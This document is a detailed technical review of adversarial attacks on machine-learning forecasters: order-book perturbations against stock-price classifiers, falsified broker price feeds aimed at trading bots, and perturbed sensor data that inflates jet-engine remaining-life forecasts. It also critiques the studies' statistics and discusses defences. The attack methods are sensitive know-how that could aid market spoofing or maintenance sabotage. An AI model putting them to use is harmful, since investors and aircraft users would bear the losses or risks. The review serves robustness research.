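Sell orders usually raise the average price in the order book because they are priced above it, while buy orders lower it. Extra supply and demand would normally have the opposite effects, but the formula only averages the listed prices and doesn't measure whether buyers or sellers are keener to trade.

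### The forecasts

Each input covers a 60-second window and contains 6,000 average prices. The model predicts whether the average will be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds after the window ends. Goldblum and colleagues set the thresholds so that a third of cases count as "about the same". They used only the first hour of trading each day, trained on 16 days and tested on the next four.

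Each stock has its own linear classifier and two neural networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has four hidden layers of 8,000 units and takes all 6,000 values at once. The LSTM, a recurrent network, processes them in order, keeping a memory of earlier values.

The models' accuracy on 10,000 test inputs ranged from 34.15% to 37.11%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Guessing would give 33.33%. Goldblum and colleagues built the models as a testbed rather than to compete with commercial systems, though they note that even profitable price predictors typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

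### From an added order to a changed input

The attacker may add shares at any of the 20 listed prices in any snapshot, but may not change the prices or remove other traders' orders. The simulation then works out what the model would see:

1. The attacker chooses a whole number of shares for each price level and snapshot.
2. Each added order stays in the book in the following snapshots.
3. When the historical record shows a trade at the same price, the simulation treats the attacker's orders there as filled and removes them.
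4. The simulation recalculates the average price for every snapshot and passes the new series to the model.

If the attacker places an order ten seconds into the minute and nobody fills it, that order alters 5,000 of the 6,000 input values. A perturbation can therefore be sparse in the number of orders and still change most of the model's input.

The study measures an attack's size in three ways. Cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, excluding transaction fees. It averaged less than \$1, because few of the orders traded and prices rose about as often as they fell. Capital is the money the attacker would need if every order went through. Relative size is the attacker's fraction of all the shares on the book during the minute. Because cost was close to zero, the study limits the input-specific attack's capital to \$100,000 instead of limiting its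 cost.

### The input-specific attack

Let $a$ stand for the attacker's orders, $P(a)$ for their effect on the book after the steps above, and $C(a)$ for the capital they need. The attacker looks for

$$\max_a \; L\big(f(\mathrm{SWA}(x + P(a))),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad C(a) \le \$100{,}000,$$

where SWA turns each snapshot into its average price and $y$ is the true label. The search starts with no orders and follows the gradient for up to 200 steps of random length. It rounds the orders to whole shares, counting any fraction of 0.05 or more as a full share. It stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer or the orders exceed the capital limit.

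This attacker knows the model's parameters, the correct answer and the entire minute, so an order in second 5 can depend on what happens in second 50. Nobody could do this in a live market, and Goldblum and colleagues use the attack to probe the models' stability, not as a realistic threat. For Ford, they report these accuracies:

| Model | No attack | Random orders | Input-specific attack | Average capital | Average relative size |
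|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.66% | 34.39% | 16.66% | \$26,808 | 0.4% |
| MLP | 36.56% | 33.12% | 7.22% | \$24,055 | 0.4% |
| LSTM | 36.40% | 37.26% | 21.76% | \$10,340 | under 0.1% |

The last two columns show averages for the input-specific attack, counting successful attempts only. On General Electric, the same attack cut accuracy from between 35% and 37% on clean data to 19.53% for the linear model, 9.87% for the MLP and 20.59% for the LSTM.

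The random orders needed more than \$2 million of capital. Goldblum and colleagues conclude from the small drop in accuracy that the models withstand noise and fail only against well-chosen orders. But accuracy is a poor test of this when a model starts so close to guessing. If random orders had scrambled the forecasts completely, about two-thirds of the correct ones would have become wrong, but enough wrong ones would have become right to keep accuracy at 33%. The Ford MLP's accuracy did fall to that level. On Nvidia, random orders raised the linear model's accuracy from 34.15% to 37.47%, so either many forecasts changed or the measurements are noisier than the stated error.

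The gradient attack also has an advantage over the random orders because it checks the true label after every step and stops once the forecast is wrong. A fairer control would let random orders do the same with the same capital. The MLP's 7.22% is far too low for scrambling alone to explain, but the study doesn't show how much of the drop a random search with this stopping rule could achieve.

### One order sequence for every minute

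For the universal attack, Goldblum and colleagues compute one sequence of orders from past data and use it on every test input. They choose a target label $t$, such as "down", and solve

$$\min_a \; \sum_i L\big(f(\mathrm{SWA}(x_i + P_i(a))),\, t\big) + \gamma R(a).$$

The sum runs over past minutes $x_i$, $R$ measures the relative size of the orders, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty on that size. The formula doesn't include the true outcome.

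The computation starts with an empty sequence and draws 200 batches of 50 past minutes. For each minute in a batch, it takes five gradient steps towards the target label. It then averages the results over the batch and adds 1.5 times the average to the sequence. It resets negative entries to zero because the attacker can only add shares. This takes 50,000 gradient calculations, the same number as 250 input-specific attacks that each run for all 200 steps, but the attacker does them only once, in advance.

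The sequence specifies price levels relative to the best offer, not dollar prices. For example, an entry might be a sell order at the fourth-best sell price, 20 seconds in. To place the order, the attacker must read the current prices from the public book, but need not compute anything about the model. The list of orders stays fixed, but the change in the average price varies from minute to minute with the size of the book and the trades that remove the orders, which is why $P_i$ has a subscript.

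One perturbation that produces "down" forecasts consists of sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this pattern both as false downward momentum and as a false turning point that makes the model predict a return to the average price. The second interpretation fits the formula better because the last sell orders normally raise the average price, so a model that then forecasts a fall is predicting a reversal.

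The attacker does not need to know future market data or the victim model's parameters. Goldblum and colleagues computed perturbations on a linear model and on an MLP, then tested each on all three kinds of model. The attacker does need to know that the victim's input is 60 seconds of size-weighted averages. In the test, the orders always start when the input window does. In a live market the window moves continuously, so the orders would line up with it only for the forecast made just as the minute of orders ends.

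### How the two attacks compare on Ford

The input-specific attack cut accuracy on Ford by 18.00 percentage points for the linear model, 29.34 for the MLP and 14.64 for the LSTM. The universal results instead give the share of correct forecasts outside the target class that the attack moves into it. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy makes the two sets of figures more comparable. Because the input-specific attack does not change forecasts that are already wrong, the result is the share of correct forecasts lost, provided both accuracies come from the same inputs.

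| Model under attack | Correct forecasts lost to the input-specific attack | Fooled by the universal attack computed on the linear model | Fooled by the universal attack computed on the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52% | 9.5% | 11.90% |
| MLP | 80% | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| LSTM | 40% | 31.21% | 40.46% |

For the MLP, the input-specific attack succeeds about twice as often as the universal attack. The whole difference should not be credited to seeing the input, because the input-specific attacker also knows the true label and may cause any error, while the universal attacker has to produce one chosen label. The denominators also differ, since the input-specific rate is measured over all correct forecasts and the universal rate only over those outside the target class.

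The universal attack has the advantage in size, at 0.8% to 0.9% of the book against 0.4% or less for the input-specific attack. But the input-specific attack stops at its first success, so its average size is a poor measure of what it could have spent. On the MLP, \$24,055 of capital corresponded to a relative size of 0.4%. If capital grows in proportion to size, 0.8% would need about \$50,000, half of what the input-specific attacker was allowed.

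Seeing the input helps an attacker little when the aim is to get one particular answer from a linear classifier, and it did not help at all in the two-label example of the previous section. Yet the table shows a large gap between the two attacks on the linear model, 52% against 12%. Seeing the input may explain part of the gap, since an attacker who sees the book can place orders when it is thin and each share has more effect. Much of the gap probably comes from the attacks' different aims and the penalty on the universal attack's size, which also distort the MLP's figures.

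The universal search wasn't optimal either. The perturbation computed on the MLP was slightly smaller than the one computed on a linear model, yet it fooled the linear model slightly more often. Better optimisation could have raised at least the lower of the two success rates.

It isn't quite clear what the universal attacker knew about the MLP. The 36.10% corresponds to 123 of 341 correctly classified inputs. Where Goldblum and colleagues give that count, they describe the victim as a different model from the one they used to compute the perturbation. The victim may have been a second MLP that they trained separately, in which case this figure also comes from a transfer attack.

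### Gradient masking in the LSTM

The LSTM appears the most robust of the three models under the input-specific attack and the least robust under the universal one. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients don't show an attacker how to change the input even though damaging perturbations exist. For example, if a model rounds its input to one decimal place, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack fails, but adding 0.1 to the input still changes the forecast. A perturbation computed on another model can avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on the attacked model's gradients.

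The successful attacks on the LSTM took up less than 0.1% of the book, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the search either found an error quickly or failed. A recurrent network's gradient can also fade as it passes back through 6,000 steps, although the study doesn't examine the cause.

The reversed ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. With 341 inputs, a fooling rate of 36% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the LSTM's sample was similar in size, its four-point lead over the MLP could be due to chance. Its lead under the perturbation from the linear model is larger, about 7.5 points. The LSTM's matching figures of 40% do not contradict the rule that an optimal input-specific attack does at least as well as a universal one, because the two percentages have different denominators.

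One could test this directly by starting the input-specific search on the LSTM from the universal orders instead of from an empty list. If the search then fooled the model on many more inputs, the original figure of 40% would reflect a failed search and not a robust model. Without such a test, we can't conclude much from the LSTM about how much seeing the input helps an attacker.

### Smaller and sparser universal attacks

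Goldblum and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation on the Ford MLP without the size penalty. It fooled 157 of the 341 inputs (46%), and its orders made up 3.8% of the book. With the penalty, the attack fooled 123 inputs at about 0.9% of the book. The penalty therefore reduced the number of fooled inputs by 22% and the attack's size by more than three-quarters, though Goldblum and colleagues call the two counts almost the same.

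The penalty produces sparse perturbations because it grows with every share, even when the entry is small. If one more share at some price and moment raises the penalty by more than it changes the forecast, the search reduces that entry to zero. Orders placed early in the minute add more to the penalty because they stay on the book longer and add to the relative size in more snapshots.

The penalised perturbation is visibly sparser in the study's plots, but Goldblum and colleagues don't count the orders in it or apply a matching penalty to the input-specific attack. Their data therefore can't confirm that limiting the number of changes widens the gap between the universal and input-specific attacks, as it does when different inputs depend on different entries.

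### Expensive shares

The input-specific attack was much less effective on Nvidia. It cut the linear model's accuracy from 34.15% to 28.98%, the MLP's from 35.69% to 27.60%, and the LSTM's from 37.11% to 35.56%. The models lost 15%, 23% and 4% of their correct forecasts, respectively.

Nvidia shares cost about \$180 at the time, against \$9 for Ford, and traded at roughly a fifth of the volume. In a thin book, each share changes the average price by a large step. Because an attacker can only order whole shares, rounding removes the fine adjustments that a gradient attack needs. The \$100,000 capital limit makes the attack harder still, since it pays for some 11,000 Ford shares but only about 550 Nvidia shares, to be placed among the minute's 120,000 combinations of price level and snapshot. Goldblum and colleagues left Nvidia out of the universal experiments, so their results don't show whether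 a fixed sequence would fail there too.

A real attacker could also place a single share at an empty price between two listed ones, an option this simulation leaves out. That order creates a new price level and can push another level out of the ten best. *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021) describes a test of this kind, which fills empty prices with minimum-size orders on the buy side, the sell side or both. The test applies the same rule to every book and uses no gradients.

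### The resemblance to spoofing

Traders were spoofing order books long before neural networks were used to read them. A spoofer places orders without intending to trade on them, to suggest supply or demand that isn't there, and usually cancels them before anyone accepts. The United States banned the practice in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Goldblum and colleagues see spoof orders as hand-made adversarial perturbations, and they warn that optimised ones might be harder to detect. In one example, their input-specific attack placed its orders mostly at the edges of the listed prices, much as a spoofer would.

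Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain that a large order at the best price has a strong effect but may well trade, leaving the spoofer with an unwanted position. Human spoofers therefore place their orders deeper in the book, balancing the effect on the price against the risk of a trade. The simulated attack's objective does not include this risk. Its orders go to the edges of the book because orders far from the average price move the average most. At least part of the resemblance to spoofing thus comes from the choice of input, and the orders might go elsewhere if the model received the book in another form.

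Fabre and Challet trained a network on Bitcoin and Ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order, given the order's size and its distance from the current price. They used the prediction to calculate whether a spoofer could expect to gain by placing that order. They found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, though the traders who placed them may not have intended to. A trader who ran this calculation before choosing each order would in effect be carrying out an input-specific attack without using gradients.

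Spoofing can also emerge without anyone optimising against a forecaster. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes simulations in which a trading agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof once it could place and cancel limit orders.

### Whether the attack would survive a live market

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) object that the order book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive. They conclude that the method suits only stocks with low trading volume. Their own attack falsifies a price feed instead. The delay is a serious problem for an attacker who chooses orders to match the current book. It matters less for a sequence computed in advance, although a late order can still land at the wrong moment or price level.

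The simulated attack did worst on Nvidia, the stock that traded least, even though a quiet market gives the attacker more time. This can happen because a thin order book with expensive shares makes the perturbation coarse. If both limits, time and coarseness, hold in practice, the most exposed stocks would be cheap ones that trade slowly, but the study includes no such stock.

The simulation also assumes that nobody responds to the attacker's orders, because it replays a historical record in which the other traders do exactly what they did in 2019. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replay as a control, because such a replay cannot react to added orders. The paper distinguishes an order's mechanical effect on the book from the indirect effect of other traders reacting to it.

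To measure the indirect effect, they inject a series of 100 orders into markets simulated by neural networks that generate order messages. They run each simulation twice, once with the injected orders visible to the network and once with them hidden, and compare the price movements. Prices responded to the visible orders in a measurable pattern for all five networks on all five Nasdaq stocks. The injected orders trade at once, whereas those in Goldblum and colleagues' attack mostly wait on the book, so the size of the response doesn't apply to that attack. A simulator of this type could still be used to test whether an attack works once the market reacts to it. However, prices in the present simulations did not drift back after the orders stopped, whereas in real markets they do.

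No gradient attack on an order-book forecaster seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment, in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (Linna, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026), studies market impact rather than attacks. For each of 48 scenarios, it adds the same artificial orders to many recorded sequences and measures the average shift in a forecaster's probabilities of "up", "down" and "unchanged". Each scenario thus works like a hand-made universal perturbation. The scenarios include market orders, cancellations, and orders that appear and then vanish, as a spoofer's would.

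The effect of each scenario also varied with the sequence before it, and this variation helped predict what the price did next. An attacker who could see the book might exploit this by choosing when to place an order or what type to place, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the attacker would gain.

In Linna and colleagues' main result, their forecaster's ranking of the scenarios had a correlation of 0.99 with historical outcomes, and its predicted direction matched them in 97.2% of the scenarios that had a clear effect. Orders do move prices, so a forecast that changes after a new order may be correct, which complicates the idea of an attack through the order book. Goldblum and colleagues score every altered input against the label from the unaltered history, so some of the forecasts they count as wrong might have come true if the orders had been real.

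## A falsified stock-price feed

An attacker can falsify a forecaster's data feed without placing orders in the market, which the attack of Goldblum and colleagues requires. In *When Bots Take Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) computed a universal perturbation for this kind of attack and tested it on six consecutive weeks of share prices. They published a revised version, *Taking Over the Stock Market*, at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in 2021, and released their code, which clarifies several points that the paper leaves open.

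### Between the broker and the trading bot

The target is a trading bot, a program that forecasts a share's price and buys or sells without human approval. A broker supplies its market data and carries out its orders. Nehemya and colleagues consider three ways to falsify that data. An intruder can intercept the connection between the broker and one bot, a dishonest broker can alter the data it sends out, or a hacker can alter the data inside an honest broker's systems. Altering the data at the broker affects every client who uses the feed.

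The false prices exist only in the data that the bot receives, and the market reacts to them only if bots trade on them. The attack places no orders that could move the real price and make the changed forecast come true, as an order-book attack might. The attacker's budget reflects the need to avoid detection rather than a financial limit. The false prices have to look like ordinary fluctuations because trading firms often filter their data for anomalies, and someone may inspect the feed after a bot behaves oddly.

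Nehemya and colleagues give two reasons for using a universal perturbation. The attacker doesn't know whether the price will rise or fall, which rules out the standard attack on the true label. They also argue that prices will have changed before the attacker can compute a perturbation for the current data. The second reason is weak in their own setting, where the feed delivers one record a minute and the networks are tiny, so a few gradient steps would take far less than a minute. A more serious obstacle to an input-specific attack is that the attacker can't change prices the bot has already received.

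The study measures forecasts only. It assumes that whoever controls the forecast controls the bot, and it doesn't simulate any trades or profits.

### From 25 minutes to 17 features

The data are one-minute records of S&P 500 shares from 2017 and early 2018. Each record contains the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the trading volume, but the models use only the closing price. They divide 25 consecutive minutes into five groups of five and compute three features for each group:

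- the logarithm of the group's average price divided by the previous group's average;
- the standard deviation of the five prices;
- the slope of the straight line that fits the five prices best.

The minute and the hour bring the total to 17. The ratio for the first group also uses the average of the five minutes before it, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

A perturbation has to change the shape of the price curve, because raising all 25 prices by the same amount would hardly affect these features. Suppose the last five closing prices are \$200.04, \$200.02, \$200.00, \$199.98 and \$199.96. An attacker can reverse their order by adding −8, −4, 0, +4 and +8 cents. The average and the standard deviation stay the same, but the slope changes from −2 to +2 cents a minute. The changes average 4.8 cents in size, or 0.024% of the price, which is about the size of the perturbations in the study.

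Three networks use these features to forecast whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The DNN has five ordinary hidden layers, the CNN begins with a convolutional layer, and the RNN begins with two LSTM layers. Their accuracies on Apple shares are 65.16%, 68.08% and 67.91%. The first version of the paper gives the same three figures for IBM, which may be a copying error.

### What an accuracy of 67% means here

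Nehemya and colleagues call these accuracies promising and write that anything above 50% can support a profitable strategy. However, in the code, "up" means the average of the next five closing prices is higher than the average of the last five. That comparison is partly predictable even when the price is not.

Let $p_1, \dots, p_5$ be the last five prices and $p_6, \dots, p_{10}$ the next five, and suppose that every change $e_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$ is an independent normal variable with mean zero. The second average then exceeds the first by

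$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(e_2 + 2e_3 + 3e_4 + 4e_5 + 5e_6 + 4e_7 + 3e_8 + 2e_9 + e_{10}).$$

The first four terms are already known when the model makes its forecast. The slope of the last five prices is $\tfrac{1}{10}(2e_2 + 3e_3 + 3e_4 + 2e_5)$, and its correlation with the difference between the averages is $25/\sqrt{26 \cdot 85} \approx 0.53$. Two mean-zero normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 68% here.

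Forecasting "up" whenever the latest slope is positive would therefore be right 68% of the time on prices that nobody can predict. The three networks do no better. A trader couldn't profit from the rule, because they would buy at the latest price, not at the average of the last five.

This also suggests why one perturbation might work on most inputs. If all three networks rely mainly on the latest slope, the same upward tilt pushes nearly every forecast towards "up", much as one pattern is best for every input to a linear forecaster. The study doesn't examine which features the networks use, so this explanation is an inference from their accuracy.

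### Computing the perturbation in batches

The attacker chooses a target label $t$, here "up". The targeted fooling rate (TFR) of a perturbation $v$ is the share of inputs that the model assigns to $t$ after $v$ is added. The attacker looks for a $v$ whose TFR exceeds a required rate and whose $L_2$ norm is at most $\epsilon$.

The search follows the original algorithm for universal attacks on images but works on batches of price windows instead of single images. Starting from $v = 0$, it skips any batch on which $v$ already achieves the required rate. For every other batch, it looks for the smallest change to $v$ that achieves that rate on the batch, applies it, and shrinks $v$ if it exceeds $\epsilon$. It keeps going through the batches until $v$ achieves the required rate on the whole sample.

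The attacker computes each addition by taking small gradient-sign steps towards the target label. The gradients pass back through the feature calculations to the 25 closing prices, so the attacker perturbs prices that can appear in a feed rather than the 17 features calculated from them.

The code that Nehemya and colleagues released uses batches of eight and a required rate of 95%. It allows ten gradient steps per batch and 20 passes through the sample, or at most 3,000 steps for 120 windows, all completed before the attack begins. An input stops contributing to the loss once the model gives the target label a probability of about 88%, so a few inputs can't dominate the search. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.2% of the share price, and no single closing price may change by more than 0.075%.

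The 120 windows come from the trading days of 2 to 4 January 2018, and their true outcomes are split about evenly between "up" and "down". Three trading days contain only 1,170 minutes, so many of the windows overlap. In effect, the attacker needs three days of past prices and a model to compute gradients on.

### How to read the success rates

On five stocks (Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple), the average targeted fooling rate was 93.12% for the DNN, 92.35% for the CNN and 93.27% for the RNN. Without perturbation, the networks forecast "up" for 51% to 52% of the inputs, so the attack raised the rate by about 41 to 43 percentage points.

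Nehemya and colleagues also report an untargeted fooling rate and describe it as the share of misclassified inputs. The code instead counts forecasts that differ from the model's forecast on clean data, whether or not that forecast was right. The results support the code's definition, because the rate under random noise is only about 15% to 17%, while the models misclassify about a third of clean inputs.

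With this definition, the two rates are consistent. In a test on 15 stocks in three price groups, the targeted rate for the most expensive shares was 91.35%. If half of the inputs already had the target label, the attack must have changed another 41.35% to that label, which is close to the reported 41.41% share of changed forecasts. The attack would then have converted about 83% of the inputs that did not already have the target label.

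| Price group | Average change per minute | Targeted fooling rate | Forecasts changed | Convertible forecasts converted | Forecasts changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over \$900 | 0.024% | 91.35% | 41.41% | 83% | 15.64% |
| \$400 to \$650 | 0.028% | 89.55% | 39.58% | 79% | 15.96% |
| \$100 to \$200 | 0.026% | 93.93% | 43.93% | 88% | 18.08% |

The fifth column can be calculated from the third if half of the inputs start with the target label. It is the most comparable to the universal fooling rates in Goldblum and colleagues' order-book study, which ranged from under 10% to 46%. An attacker who can write any closing price into the feed has much finer control than one who can only add orders to an order book that already holds many.

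Random noise of the same average size raised the targeted rate by less than two percentage points. This comparison overstates the attack's advantage, because noise pushes some forecasts up and others down, and most of these changes cancel out in a targeted rate. The share of changed forecasts is a fairer measure. On the first five stocks, the designed perturbation changed 41% to 43% of forecasts, about two and a half times the 15% to 17% that noise changed.

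### Transfer between the three networks

A real attacker probably wouldn't know the bot's parameters, so Nehemya and colleagues also applied each perturbation to the two networks it wasn't computed on. This barely changed the targeted rates, which were 94.25% to 95.04% for IBM and 93.16% to 94.62% for Apple. The released code contains the rates on the original networks, which were 94.37% to 95.33% for IBM and 93.87% to 93.95% for Apple.

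Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the shared preprocessing. All three networks use the same averages, standard deviations and slopes, though the code also gives the DNN two clock features. They also learn to predict the same label from the same stock's history. The experiment therefore covers an attacker who knows the network's features, forecasting task and training data but not its architecture. A bot that also used trading volume, or forecast over another horizon, might react differently to the same false prices. The experiment also doesn't apply a perturbation computed for one stock to another.

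### Six weeks of decline

The six test sets cover consecutive weeks from 5 January to 15 February 2018, with 200 windows per stock and week. The perturbation keeps the same shape throughout. The table averages the results for the three networks. Its fourth column shows the share of "down" forecasts on clean data that the attack turned into "up", assuming that it turned almost no "up" forecasts into "down". The published figures support this assumption, because in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and week, the share of changed forecasts is within half a percentage point of the rise in the share of "up" forecasts.

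| Week | Forecast "up" on clean data | Forecast "up" under attack | "Down" forecasts converted | Forecasts changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.7% | 99.3% | 98% | 24% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 97.6% | 95% | 24% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 96.9% | 93% | 16% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 96.4% | 93% | 15% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 79.6% | 60% | 8% |
| 6 | 56.4% | 87.7% | 72% | 9% |

The targeted rate understates the attack's decline. Between the first week and the fifth, the rate fell by about 20 points, while the share of "down" forecasts that the attack converted fell from 98% to 60%.

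Nehemya and colleagues expected the perturbation to work best soon after the days it was computed on. They treat the fifth week as an exception because the market fell sharply several times between 2 and 8 February. They argue that it is hard to make a model forecast a rise in a falling market. But the networks forecast "up" for 49% of the clean inputs that week, about as often as in the second and fourth weeks.

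Much of what looks like ageing may instead be the effect of wider price swings. Wider swings make the slopes steeper, so a fixed change of 0.02% reverses fewer of them. Random noise has no preferred direction that could go out of date, yet the share of forecasts it changed (last column) fell by about two-thirds.

A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the models' scores and the shifts caused by noise both follow normal distributions. The noise figures imply that the typical shift, relative to the spread of the scores, was about 30% as large in the fifth week as in the first. For the designed perturbation, the figure is about 36%. It therefore lost slightly less of its effect than noise did, whereas it should have lost more if ageing had weakened the design. The percentages are approximate because they come from averages over five stocks and the first week's rate is close to its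 ceiling.

An attacker could separate the two causes by computing a new perturbation of the same size on data from the end of January. If it worked no better in February than the old one, the drop in success rate would come from volatility, and the attacker would need a larger perturbation to reverse it. Larger perturbations might also be easier to hide in a volatile market.

### What an input-specific attack could have added

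Nehemya and colleagues compare their universal perturbation only with random noise, not with an input-specific attack. With the same target and budget, an input-specific attack could raise the average targeted rate by at most seven or eight percentage points, because the universal attack already reaches 92% to 93%. In the fifth week, it could raise the rate by up to 20 points.

The input-specific attacker might instead have the advantage of needing a smaller perturbation. A window with a slope just below zero needs only a slight tilt, while the universal attacker adds the full pattern to every window, including those the model already forecasts as "up". A useful baseline would be the average change an input-specific attack needs to reach the same 92%.

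The perturbation may change all 25 closing prices, and its reported size of about 0.02% is the average change over those 25 minutes. At each step, the code changes only the eight or nine prices with the largest gradients, but it can choose different minutes at the next step, and the study doesn't count how many prices end up changed. The tests add the perturbation to separate windows, always in the same position, so they don't show whether it could keep that position as a live window moves forward.

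### Defences against a known perturbation

The published version by Nehemya and colleagues adds three defences, including detectors that classify inputs as clean or perturbed. One detector compares each input with its five nearest neighbours in a set of labelled examples, and the other is a small neural network. The training set contains 20,000 inputs, a tenth of which carry the perturbations that the detectors are meant to find.

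In the code's saved output, the network finishes training with 94% accuracy. Labelling every input "clean" would already give 90%, so the network may recognise as few as 41% of the perturbed inputs it was trained on. Training a detector this way also gives the defender an unrealistic advantage, because the detector sees the attacker's pattern in advance. An attacker could try shuffling the sample to get a different pattern, a method that worked on image networks.

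The second defence retrains the forecasting model on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs with their true labels. The code gives these results for Apple's DNN:

| Perturbed share of training data | Accuracy | Targeted fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.75% | 94.37% |
| 10% | 65.66% | 94.00% |
| 20% | 67.58% | 88.17% |
| 30% | 61.66% | 76.17% |
| 40% | 55.00% | 71.33% |

When the model is retrained on data that is 40% perturbed, the attack still converts about 43% of the forecasts it could convert, down from 89% before retraining. The model also loses three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, perhaps because the perturbations make the latest slope unreliable and the model relies on little else. The code computes accuracy on both clean test data and a held-out part of the mixed training data, and it isn't clear which the table shows. If the table shows accuracy on the mixed data,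 some of the drop comes from the perturbed inputs themselves.

Even the 71% probably overstates the protection, because the code tests the retrained model against the old perturbation, and a determined attacker would compute a new one. Adversarial training in the image studies addresses this by recomputing the perturbations as the model changes.

The third defence, comparing feeds from several brokers, doesn't require knowing the perturbation. On a \$170 share, the average change is about four cents, which is easy to overlook in a single price series but not when compared with a second copy of the same prices. The comparison takes time and money, and fails if the attacker controls all the feeds or changes the data after the check. A bot could also make a cheaper check within a single feed. The attack changes the closing price but not the minute's highest and lowest prices, so some false closing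 prices may fall outside that minute's recorded range. Nehemya and colleagues' models don't use the highest and lowest prices.

### Later attacks on stock forecasts

*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) places the attacker on the victim's own machine, where comparing prices between brokers would not detect the attack. It describes sample malware that changes the input inside the software library that runs the forecasting model. Because the malware has access to both the data and the model's gradients, it can compute a new perturbation for each price series.

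The model, called N-HiTS, reads 100 days of share prices and forecasts the next 20. Luszczynski argues that shifting such a forecast up or down gains an attacker little if its trend stays the same, so his attack targets the slope $m$ of the forecast. For an upward or downward target, it minimises

$$c\,e^{-t d m},$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for a rise and $-1$ for a fall, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. One version measures the slope between the first and last forecast days, and the other fits a line through all 20. The attacks doubled the slope of the model's forecasts and reduced the accuracy of a detector of perturbed inputs to 57%.

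The experiment tests a different model and aim, so it doesn't show whether Nehemya and colleagues' fixed pattern would work on a current forecaster. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, that proprietary data and systems make results in this field hard to reproduce directly. They also find that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial operating conditions.

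## Remaining-life forecasts for jet engines

The share-price bots forecast a direction, so an attack either changed a forecast or didn't. A maintenance model instead forecasts how much longer a machine can run before it fails, a number known as its remaining useful life. Two studies attack such models on the same simulated jet engines from NASA. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) computes a new perturbation for each input, while *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) uses one perturbation for all inputs. The second study reuses two of the first study's trained networks, but the studies differ in so many other ways that their results don't show which kind of attack does more damage.

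### Engines that run until they fail

*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) describes how the engines were simulated. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear. Its air flow and efficiency then deteriorate exponentially, and a thermodynamic model calculates the resulting sensor readings.

According to *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, NASA's description of the dataset, each row is a snapshot from one operating cycle, with three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The training engines run until they fail, so a developer can count the true remaining life at every cycle. The test engines' records stop before failure, and the model has to forecast how many cycles are left.

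Both attack studies use FD001, the simplest of the four main subsets. Its 100 training engines and 100 test engines all have the same operating condition and type of fault. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) found that 22 of the 40 publications they reviewed used FD001. They also warn that researchers have used the NASA data so inconsistently that not all published comparisons are valid.

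Seven of the 21 sensors never change in FD001, which leaves 14. Both studies attack an LSTM and a GRU, a similar recurrent network with a simpler memory. Each network reads the last 80 cycles from the 14 sensors, or 1,120 numbers. Mode and Hoque also attack a CNN that reads 100 cycles.

### When a numeric forecast counts as fooled

Mode and Hoque define an adversarial example as an input with a perturbation that stays within the size limit and changes the forecast. Almost any perturbation changes a numerical forecast at least slightly, so they measure damage by the root mean squared error (RMSE), in cycles.

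Basak and colleagues set a threshold. They count a window as fooled if the forecast is more than 10% above the true remaining life:

$$f(x+v) > 1.1\,y.$$

Only forecasts that are too long count, because they may delay maintenance until the engine fails in use. A forecast that is too short wastes money because the airline services the engine early. RMSE treats both errors alike, but NASA's 2008 forecasting challenge on similar data used an asymmetric score.

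The threshold is relative because a small overestimate matters more near the end of an engine's life. The fooling rate therefore depends on how late in the engine's life the forecasts come. If an attack raises every forecast of an otherwise perfect model by 8 cycles, it fools every window with fewer than 80 cycles left and no others. Basak and colleagues also report the mean absolute percentage error, which gives late windows extra weight in the same way. An error of 8 cycles is 80% of the true value when 10 cycles remain and 8% when 100 remain.

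Even without an attack, forecasts exceed the threshold for 28.41% of test windows with the LSTM and 20.87% with the GRU, so only the increase above these rates measures the effect of the perturbation.

### A new perturbation for each window

Mode and Hoque use the fast gradient sign method and a 100-step iterative version of it, limiting each change to 0.3 on the normalised sensor scale. That is 30% of a sensor's range if they scaled each sensor from 0 to 1, as Basak and colleagues do with the same networks. Mode and Hoque call the attack stealthy because the false values often stay within the limits of the sensor measurements, but a jump of that size would stand out in a smooth series.

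The iterated attack moves each entry by 0.003 per step, so an entry reaches the full 0.3 only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. It usually changes the data less than the one-step attack but increases the RMSE more. The one-step attack increased the RMSE by 231% for the CNN, 234% for the LSTM and 194% for the GRU. The iterated attack increased it by 394%, 451% and 446%, respectively.

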